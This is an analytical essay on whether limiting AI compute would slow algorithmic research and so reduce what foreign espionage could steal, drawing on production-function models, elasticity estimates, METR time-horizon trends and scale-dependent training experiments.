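# Limiting compute to slow AI research, and what that does to the risk of espionage

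## The argument and the terms it uses

Companies improve large AI models by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power. They find these methods mostly by trial and error. A researcher changes a model's design or training data, trains a new version, and compares it with the old one, and every trial requires chips. Some researchers therefore argue that if a government limits the computing power AI companies may use, research will slow down, the companies will hold fewer unpublished discoveries, and foreign intelligence services will have less to steal.

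The argument is part of a wider debate about whether the United States should slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slower pace. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, answered that the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Qi (2026) reported his remark, citing Reuters, in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

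### What laboratories do with compute

Compute is the computing power used for AI, counted in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). A laboratory uses it to run experiments, to carry out the final training run that produces a model for release, to run AI agents that write code and conduct studies for the research staff, and to answer customers' queries. Experiment compute is the part used to try out ideas.

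Work outside the final training run takes a larger share of research compute spending than the usual talk of "training costs" suggests. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies' research compute budgets with the cost of their final runs. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and 9.6% of that went to final runs. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for things like experiments at various sizes, synthetic data (training material that models generate) and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, and these figures are shares of spending. The experiments' share of the actual arithmetic is probably lower, because chips stand idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

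The effect of a limit depends on what it applies to. A government could forbid any single training run above, for example, 10^27 operations. That would stop the largest models, but a laboratory could still run thousands of smaller experiments, and most of its research spending could continue. A total compute limit is a ceiling on all the compute a laboratory or a country may use. It affects experiments only indirectly, because the laboratory decides what to cut. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a laboratory that might use 64% of its compute for research that makes models more capable, 19% for customers, and the remainder for safeguards, other research and idle time. If a total limit halved that laboratory's compute and its managers dropped everything except capabilities research, that research would fall from 64% of the original compute to 50%,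 a cut of about a fifth. No company could give up all its customers for long, but a laboratory in a race has a reason to protect its experiments first.

Other proposals therefore cap the research share directly. Larsen and Dean would limit capabilities research to 15% of compute and move the rest to customers and safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios of AI's future, suggested 20% for research and training, down from what he took to be about half. In the same interview, recorded in July 2026 and published by 80,000 Hours as *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he guessed that progress would slow by 25% or 50%, and said that he had not thought it through in detail. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a different option, which leaves the amount of compute alone and weakens the research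 agents. Companies would have to wait, perhaps for nine months, after a model finished training before using it for AI research.

### How researchers measure better methods

Algorithmic progress means improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. The standard measure is the compute-equivalent gain: how many times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. With a gain of 2, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains, a new method reaches the same result with half the compute. Multiplying the gain by the compute a laboratory really has gives what researchers call effective compute:

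effective compute = compute-equivalent gain × training compute

A laboratory that trains with 10^25 operations and has a gain of 4 produces a model that would once have taken 4 × 10^25 operations.

Gains from separate methods roughly multiply, so people often add them up in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that many gains are about 1.2x, some are about 2x, and an occasional one is about 10x. It takes nearly thirteen 1.2x gains to equal one 10x gain, so the number of secrets a laboratory has is a poor guide to what a thief could gain from them.

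The speed of this progress is surprisingly unclear. One Epoch AI analysis gives a best guess of a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and attributes much of the gain to better data. This affects the risk of theft, because an employee may be able to remember a new design in a few sentences but would have to copy a large collection of training tasks as files.

Some methods are also scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with training compute. Epoch AI's example compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Scale-dependence supports the argument for limiting compute because a laboratory that can run only small experiments may never notice how good such a method is, and a thief with few chips gains little by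 stealing it.

### What an adversary can obtain

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who steals a copy can run the model on their own chips the same day, without the owner's monitoring, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The weights alone do not explain how to build the next model, so their value falls as newer models appear. The files are very large, and Kokotajlo points out that a data centre could have an outgoing cable too slow to carry them.

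Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. They are found in code, in documents and in people's heads. An adversary that obtains them still needs chips and staff to train a model, but it can then build its own models more cheaply and keep improving them. It also learns which experiments failed, so it doesn't have to repeat them.

An adversary needs neither for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers and training its own model on them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, Anthropic's model, in this way. In an early case that Epoch AI describes, a distilled model called DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher model's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. DistilBERT was a small language model by present standards, so these figures may not hold for frontier systems.

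Competitors also learn a lot just from seeing that something works, which no security department can prevent. Kokotajlo's example is Anthropic's heavy investment in coding agents, which other companies could watch succeed and then imitate.

### The argument as premises

The AI Futures Project gave the clearest statement of the core idea in July 2026, in the transparency plan that goes with its scenario *AI 2040*. The group considers it extremely hard to keep research methods from a determined state. Its main remedy for leaks is therefore "to prevent new algorithmic secrets from being developed in the first place". (In that scenario governments hold research back by direct regulation and let the stock of chips grow.) A limit on compute is another route to the same end, and the argument for it has five steps:

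1. With less total compute, a laboratory runs fewer and smaller experiments.
2. Fewer and smaller experiments slow algorithmic progress.
3. When algorithmic progress is slower, a laboratory holds fewer unpublished insights at any given time.
4. Laboratories cannot reliably guard their insights.
5. So slower research reduces what espionage can take.

Less compute almost necessarily means fewer experiments, though a laboratory has some room to protect its research by cutting other uses of compute. The natural evidence for this is company accounts and the experience of firms with few chips. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. It lists greater difficulty in running experiments among the poorer companies' disadvantages.

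People disagree most about whether running fewer experiments slows progress by much. A researcher with half the chips may drop the least promising half of the experiments and lose very little. Economists study the question with models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), for instance, assumes that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms, and derives how a slowdown in compute would affect AI abilities. Training experiments can test whether methods help only at large scale. Historical records point the other way from the models. Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute went into developing 36 methods behind two well-known language models and concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. If Barnett is right, this step of the argument is weak, however bad security is.

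The claim that slower progress means fewer secrets assumes that each secret lasts as long as before. The average number of secrets a laboratory holds is the rate at which it makes discoveries times how long each one stays secret. A laboratory that makes ten discoveries a month and keeps each one secret for a year holds 120 secrets. If it makes discoveries at half that rate and still keeps each one secret for a year, it holds 60. But secrets might last longer and keep their value longer, because if research slows everywhere, rivals take longer to rediscover the same things. Evidence on this point has to come from the record of how far research runs ahead of what companies publish and release.

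The evidence on guarding insights consists of theft cases and the judgement of people who know laboratory security. The public statements are mostly second-hand. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview page from October 2025, Kokotajlo says security experts at major laboratories told him that the Chinese state had probably penetrated the laboratories already and that "if they really wanted something, they could take it". He assumes deep penetration of every US AI company, and concedes that little about this is public. People who try to quantify the problem use a leak fraction, the share of a project's algorithmic progress that an adversary obtains and can use. The AI Futures Project's rough guesses range from about 14% to 67%, depending on how closed the research is.

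Even if all four premises hold, they show only that a thief would gain less, and that may still be enough to do harm. Estimating how much less requires calculating what a given theft is worth to an adversary with a given number of chips. Scenario plans then help show whether a government could impose a limit on compute and maintain it.

### Fast research with restricted release

*Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping research compute, while companies continue to deploy AI. The rival approach is nearly the reverse, letting research and internal use continue at full speed while limiting which models or abilities outsiders may use.

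Supporters of restricted release argue that a company can use a new model for drug discovery or materials research under its own supervision long before it would be safe to sell it to everyone. A slowdown, they say, delays the results of that research along with the dangers.

Defence is probably the best reason for the approach. A model that finds flaws in software can go first to the people who maintain that software, so they can repair it before attackers have a comparable model. If a government slows its own laboratories but the attackers' suppliers do not slow down, the defenders lose this head start.

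Another argument is about keeping a lead over other countries. Johnson's remark about the competitive edge is one version of it, and Qi reports another from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted laboratories held accountable for what they create but thought it important to stay ahead of China. Someone who takes this view can accept some leakage, because a country that discovers things first has them for a while before anyone steals them and can spend part of that time improving its security.

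Restricted release works well against distillation, because an outsider cannot collect answers from a model it cannot use. But it does nothing to protect the weights and insights inside the laboratory, which accumulate faster when research is fast and release is slow. Kokotajlo also has an objection largely unrelated to espionage. He thinks it is bad for a government or a few companies to have AI far beyond what the public has or understands, and restricted release widens that gap by design.

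### Keeping a lead and containing a method

People on both sides of this debate tend to conflate the goal of staying ahead of a rival with the goal of containment, which means keeping dangerous methods out of anyone's hands, including those of terrorists, domestic companies and covert projects. A covert project is a secret AI programme that breaches an agreement, usually with a small share of the world's compute. A country can be far ahead of its rival and still fail at containment, because containment depends on which dangerous methods exist and who has them, not on the country's relative position.

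A made-up example shows how a slowdown can succeed at containment but still let a rival catch up. A leading country makes ten units of algorithmic progress a year. Its rival makes four of its own and steals half of the leader's, so it gains nine. If the leader slows to five, the rival gains four plus two and a half, or six and a half. The rival's progress has dropped by more than a quarter, as containment intends, but it now gains on the leader every year. If the rival instead makes only one unit of its own and copies 80% of the leader's, the same slowdown takes it from nine units a year to five, the same rate as the leader.

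Kokotajlo believes the real world is closer to the second case. He argues that so much Chinese progress comes from American progress that the most effective way to slow China is for the United States to slow itself. He expects China to catch up only a little as a result. Oddly, this means a leading country with poor security has much less to lose from slowing down than one with excellent security.

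Better methods also affect the two goals differently. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that as training becomes more efficient, more actors can afford a model of a given ability (the access effect), and the best-equipped developers can reach abilities that nobody had before (the performance effect). The performance effect matters mainly to someone concerned with the lead. The access effect is the problem for containment, and it arises even without theft once a method is public.

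This is also why it matters whether a policy holds back chips or ideas. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, favours limiting hardware and letting software advance slowly, but concedes a large drawback, which is that software progress, unlike hardware progress, is likely to leak to covert projects. Parrack, writing for the same group, defends a slowdown on the grounds that a hardware lead is durable. In Parrack's view, the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, a lead of several years, while the research lead is only a few months, so the United States could lose some of those months and keep its main advantage. That defence fits a cap on research compute, which leaves the chips available for other uses, but a limit on total compute that bound only the United States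 would reduce the ninefold advantage.

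## Economic models of how much a compute cut slows research

A laboratory that loses half its chips still has all its researchers, who can make up for some of the lost compute by choosing their experiments more carefully. The more they can make up for, the less a compute limit slows research.

Economists study questions like this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. In AI research the inputs are experiment compute and labour (the thinking and coding that researchers do), and the output is algorithmic progress.

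### Diminishing returns to compute

The simplest common version is the Cobb-Douglas function:

speed of progress = constant × compute^a × labour^b

The exponent a measures how strongly progress responds to compute. Cutting compute by a factor of n makes progress n^a times slower, so halving compute would halve the speed of progress if a were 1 and have no effect if a were 0.

Forecasters often guess that a, the exponent on compute, is around one half, and a small survey behind the scenario *AI 2027* implies about 0.43. With an exponent of 0.43 and a fixed staff of human researchers, cutting compute to a fifth roughly halves the rate of progress, since 5^0.43 is about 2.

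A compute cut affects research differently once AI agents do the work, because the agents also run on chips. The cut then reduces both the number of experiments and the number of researchers. The laboratory runs fewer agents, but each can still work at its old speed. This slows research a little less than keeping all the agents and slowing them down would, because ten times as many workers get less done than the same workers sped up tenfold, since they duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results.

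If experiments and labour each have an exponent of 0.5, and crowding halves the exponent on the number of workers to 0.25, total compute has a combined exponent of 0.75. The survey figures give the same total, with 0.43 for experiments and 0.32 for the number of agents. With this exponent, cutting compute to a fifth makes progress about 3.3 times slower. The real slowdown might be a bit larger, since a laboratory short of chips may also have to run its agents more slowly.

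| Cut in compute | Human researchers, exponent 0.43 | Automated research, exponent 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times less | 1.3 times slower | 1.7 times slower |
| 5 times less | 2.0 times slower | 3.3 times slower |
| 10 times less | 2.7 times slower | 5.6 times slower |

All of these numbers are based on guesses and a small survey. The tenfold row is the least reliable, because the exponents describe what happens near today's mix of chips and researchers, and a tenfold cut moves a laboratory far from that mix.

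The table's figures also apply only if research loses compute in the same proportion as everything else. In Larsen and Dean's example, the laboratory protected its research, which lost only about a fifth of its compute when the total halved. Its progress would slow by about a tenth with an exponent of 0.43, and by about a sixth with 0.75. So a limit on total compute has to be severe to slow research much, unless it comes with a limit on the share used for research.

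### Substitutes and complements

In the Cobb-Douglas function, a given percentage cut in compute always does the same proportional damage, however scarce compute already is. That might be wrong. Researchers may cope easily with the first cut and be unable to cope with the third. A more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, allows for this:

research effort = [γ × compute^ρ + (1 − γ) × labour^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

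Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can replace one input with the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and researchers can make up for many of the missing chips by designing better experiments. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and better experiment design soon stops helping much. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas.

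In the extreme case, σ = 0, every experiment needs a fixed amount of compute and a fixed amount of labour, so having more of one is useless without more of the other. If compute is the scarce input, a fivefold cut makes research five times slower. But if a laboratory has more chips than its staff can use, the first part of a cut doesn't slow its research. Even with strong complementarity, then, a limit works only if compute is what is holding the laboratory back.

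### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had done. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. For each one, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of compute and the amount of compute used for research.

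Their method relies on prices. A company that wants to do its research as cheaply as possible will use more chips per researcher when chips become cheaper relative to researchers. How far it shifts shows how replaceable the two are:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If computing power became ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per researcher would rise tenfold if σ were 1 and stay the same if σ were 0. In reality, wages rose, computing power became much cheaper and the companies shifted heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

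They then tried a second version, because the baseline ignores the growing size of the models. An experiment that was close to the frontier in 2018 would be tiny today. If researchers need to test ideas at nearly full scale, what counts is how many such tests they can afford:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The factor x is the benefit of extrapolating from small experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of full size, x is 1,000. In this version, the estimated elasticity σ is −0.10. Elasticity can't be negative in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the result implies that the inputs are nearly perfect complements.

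The two versions give opposite answers because one uses the price of a unit of computing power, which fell relative to wages, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on what was being priced. When the price is falling, that suggests they can substitute computing power for labor, but when the price is rising, it suggests they have no alternative to running experiments.

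| Elasticity σ | Five times less compute | A hundred times less compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 1.8 times slower | 2.8 times slower |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2 times slower | 10 times slower |
| 0.5 (complements) | 3 times slower | about 50 times slower |
| 0 (perfect complements) | 5 times slower | 100 times slower |

This table applies the CES formula to a cut, with equal weights on compute and labour, progress proportional to research effort, and compute as the scarce input in the last row. The results for different values of σ differ only in degree for a fivefold cut, but they differ enormously for a very deep cut, where the substitutes case stops being believable. With σ = 2.58, a laboratory with no chips would still make progress at about a third of its old speed. Nobody can improve a language model for long without training one, so σ = 2.58 can at most describe the effect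 of modest changes in compute.

The data are also weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. (Denain and Wu's later figures, in which final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending that year, suggest a very different split, though the two sources may separate research from training differently.) It would do no harm if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but if the true ratio changed over time, that could ruin the second estimate, because a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Using a fixed ratio also puts the same training-compute figures on both sides of the equation, so the second version's very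 close fit is less impressive than it looks.

The baseline estimate is also unstable. It falls to 1.49 when the sample starts in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is just below 1, which makes the inputs complements and is close to Cobb-Douglas. The estimate from the second version stays near or below zero in every check. A Cobb-Douglas exponent of around one half looks like a reasonable compromise, though the evidence for it is thin.

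In the near-frontier version of the equation, the number of experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. If a government cuts both by a factor of five, the ratio stays the same, and so does the number of experiments at the new, smaller frontier. The equation then predicts no slowdown in algorithmic progress, although the models themselves would be smaller. A limit that cuts research compute while final training runs keep growing would slow progress a great deal. The equation probably understates the slowdown when both are cut, because a laboratory would still have its old large models and want methods that work at their scale. Still, the near-zero result does not prove that any compute limit would slow progress, as some people claim, because a limit may also reduce training compute.

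Whitfill and Wu mainly studied whether AI could set off explosive progress by doing AI research on a fixed stock of chips. In their model, this is plausible if compute and labour are substitutes. If they are complements, it happens only if ideas become easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. So if σ is high, a government's limit on chips slows human researchers only a little, and later it might not stop automated research from speeding up.

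Tom Davidson of Forethought argues that researchers can find workarounds to a shortage of compute. Whitfill and Wu suggest that these are likely to include choosing experiments more carefully and refining ideas in small runs before a large one. In their formula, such workarounds raise x. If researchers become ten times better at extrapolating from small runs, they can lose nine tenths of their research compute and still learn as much. The possible savings depend on how reliably small runs predict the results of large ones, which is in doubt for methods whose benefits change with scale. Laboratories also had good reasons to adopt the easy workarounds before any limit, and those already in use can't make up for a later cut.

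### Cutting the amount and cutting the growth

The calculations so far compare a laboratory before and after a sudden loss of chips. But laboratories add compute every year, and a government might slow that growth without taking any chips away. Whitfill and colleagues modelled this slower growth.

They measured AI progress by the time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length here indicates difficulty, and a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

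The derivation has three steps. The time horizon depends on effective compute, the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute C. Algorithms improve through experiment compute E, and ideas get harder to find as algorithms get better:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures the returns to experiments and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Because they get harder, a constant amount of compute yields smaller and smaller percentage gains. To keep algorithms improving at a steady percentage rate, a laboratory has to keep increasing its experiments, and in the long run

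growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

In the last step, Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiment compute and training compute grow together. Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute had grown at steady exponential rates for years, and in this model that can only happen if the two growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

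They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the old trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen during the slow period. In an alternative version, where extra training compute helps less and less, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

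The model was checked against two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each developed with the same methods at several sizes. Within each family, the time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test the link between experiment compute and better algorithms, which is the one that matters for the stock of secrets.

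The equations can also show what different limits would do to that stock. The main equation leaves out labour, and Whitfill and colleagues borrow an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI and derive algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year (with a 95% interval from 2 to 37). Using those central figures:

- A one-time fivefold cut, after which compute grows as fast as before, leaves algorithms permanently behind by a factor of about 4.6, or some fifteen months. The percentage rate of progress drops at first and then recovers.
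- A fixed ceiling, under which compute stops growing, slows progress more and more. The rate halves after about nine months if λ is 1, and after about 21 months if λ is 0.43.

A one-time cut is therefore a weak defence against espionage. It delays when a thief can get each method, but once progress has recovered, the laboratory adds unpublished methods as quickly as before. Keeping the stock of unpublished methods small requires holding down the growth of compute year after year.

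Leaving out labour is a big simplification, and Whitfill and colleagues add it back in an appendix. They give human researchers about two thirds of the weight in algorithmic research and assume their number grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than in the model without labour. This result is less reassuring for compute limits than it sounds, because much of the slowdown comes from slower growth in the size of training runs, which a thief cannot steal. For algorithmic progress alone, the same formula gives a slowdown of about 30% if a limit reduces compute growth from quadrupling every year to doubling.

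The model also excludes software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve algorithms, the better algorithms provide more and better AI researchers, and progress speeds up without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their forecasts hold only until such a process begins.

### The model against the figures for 2026

The old trend, with time horizons doubling every seven months, did not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November 2026. Time horizons would then grow about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold on the old trend. If time horizons and compute grow at proportional rates, the doubling time of compute must have nearly halved as well. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of frontier models was growing by 4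 to 5 times a year. It would now have to grow by roughly 15 to 23 times a year.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Epoch AI, October 2026). In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, also see signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but say these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

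A leading company's training compute can grow faster than the world's compute, because the company can buy a growing share of the world's chips or move chips from serving customers to training. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about fourfold growth a year, against threefold at OpenAI, according to You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Compute grows faster than spending, since a dollar buys more computing power each year. But for fourfold growth in spending to produce fifteenfold growth in compute, a dollar would have to buy nearly four times as much computing power every year, and chips do not improve that fast.

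So either the proportional relationship no longer holds or one of the measurements is misleading. The doubling time seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and it changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. METR may also have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, an untested bias that would affect the trend.

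A tenfold increase in the time horizon is also easier to achieve at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This would make some of the earlier progress look too fast. It can't easily explain the recent speed-up, because the best models had already reached a time horizon of about an hour by March 2025.

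A more damaging objection is that time horizons may be a poor measure of how useful AI is in research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most work in a laboratory. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's results with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If Naam is right, METR's trend overstates how quickly AI is becoming useful in real research, and it conflicts less with the chip figures.

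Laboratories may also have found a better use for their compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, had already reported growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Laboratories initially used little compute for this, so they could increase that amount very quickly while their total compute grew at a normal rate. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet. If this explanation is correct, compute still drives progress, and the proportional model's mistake is to treat all compute as one input.

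### When AI supplies the labour

The remaining explanation is that AI labour has begun to speed up research, which Whitfill and colleagues ruled out by assumption. METR investigated this at Anthropic with unusual access to internal data. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months, and that AI is probably most of the reason the faster pace continues. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a wide uncertainty range for the speed-up, from about 1.3 to 3 times.

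Cotra used a Cobb-Douglas function to estimate how much AI must increase research labour to double the overall pace of AI progress. Training compute also improves models, so if it only keeps growing at its usual pace, algorithmic progress must speed up by more than a factor of two. Cotra settles on a range of 2 to 3. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, labour must rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks today's figure may be about 10. Informal estimates from Anthropic's staff are around 12. Anthropic stated that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and from this Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's modelling.

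If METR has the cause right, these figures mean that Whitfill and Wu's result of nearly zero for σ is probably too low, and that a cut in experiment compute alone would slow research by less than the size of the cut. If experiment compute and labour were perfect complements (σ = 0) and compute were the scarce input, no amount of AI labour could have sped up algorithmic progress while experiment compute stayed on its old path. Under the CES formula with equal weights, even unlimited labour can only double research effort when σ is 0.5, and a threefold speed-up requires a σ above about 0.6.

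That inference depends on evidence that few people can examine. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. Mowshowitz notes that METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how close the company is to running short of compute for experiments.

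Recent theory does not settle how much a compute cut would slow research either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines how AI labour replaces human labour and deliberately leaves out experiment compute, though it says this could be a strong complement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the compute used to run experiments, run AI researchers and train new models, and discusses how a shortage of any of the three could hold back progress.

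The slowdown depends on which of these uses a government limits. If it limits only experiment compute, AI agents can keep doing research and looking for workarounds. With an exponent of 0.5, a fivefold cut in experiment compute slows progress by a factor of about 2.2. A fivefold cut in all the compute a laboratory uses for research also reduces the number of agents, and slows progress by a factor of about 3.3. A fixed ceiling on arithmetic operations would still allow more AI labour each year as newer chips replaced old ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

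## Training experiments on whether new methods need scale

Small training runs use little compute, so a laboratory with few chips can still do good research if small runs reliably show which methods will help a large model. Researchers have tested this by training small models with old and new methods and measuring how the benefit of the new methods changes with model size.

### The transformer and the LSTM

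A widely cited statistical study of hundreds of language models estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained old and new designs under matched conditions to find out which methods were responsible.

They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM of the kind researchers used before 2017. They also built a "retro" transformer by changing four components back to roughly their original form. They trained each design at about a dozen sizes, from 1.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 29 million for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTM. Today's large models have hundreds of billions. They trained every model on the same web text. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia chip.

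The measure of success was pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss is how badly it predicts passages it has not seen. For each design, the loss fell with compute along a curve of this form:

loss − 1.9 = constant × compute^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the modern transformer's training compute makes its compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger.

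The first version of the paper gave a gain of 28 at 10^17 operations and, by extrapolation, about 91 at 2017 compute levels. In November 2026, Gundlach and colleagues revised the gain to 7.9 at about 10^15 operations, 29 at a lower loss that needs a larger run, and 77 at 2017 levels. The two transformers, by contrast, have nearly the same exponent, so the components that changed after 2017 help about as much at small sizes as at large ones.

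### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other method whose gain grows with scale is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more text. When more compute is available, the Kaplan rule, from a 2020 paper, puts most of it into a bigger model, while the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 paper, increases model size and the amount of text about equally.

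Gundlach and colleagues made this comparison without training any models. They assumed the Chinchilla equations are correct and calculated how much compute a developer would waste by following the Kaplan rule. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.2 at 10^20 operations, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for a notable model in 2023) and roughly 18 at 10^24. They do not know which developers followed the Kaplan rule, so the historical gain may have been smaller.

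### Small improvements overlap

Gundlach and colleagues tested the remaining methods by swapping components one at a time, including the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the way the model represents word order. Most changes gave modest gains, below a factor of 2, and common learning-rate schedules hardly differed.

The gains also did not multiply when methods were combined. Multiplying the separate gains gives about 3.5x for the move from the retro to the modern transformer, but the measured gain was 1.3x. For the whole path from the LSTM to the modern transformer, the product is 21.7x and the measured gain was 7.9x. This is probably because several methods fix the same weakness, so the last one a developer adopts has little left to fix.

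This weakens the case for the common practice of adding up a laboratory's secrets in orders of magnitude. A thief who took ten small methods might gain much less than the product of their separate gains, but a thief who took only five of them might get most of the benefit. The overlap may depend on the methods, because in another team's experiment, three different small improvements together gave slightly more than the product of their separate gains.

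### Progress with training compute held fixed

Some of the apparent steady progress in methods comes from existing methods becoming more useful as models grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses the paper's first version to show how large this effect could be. The total gain from better methods between 2017 and 2025 is 21,400-fold if training compute grows as it actually did, but only 155-fold if training compute stays at 10^18 operations throughout.

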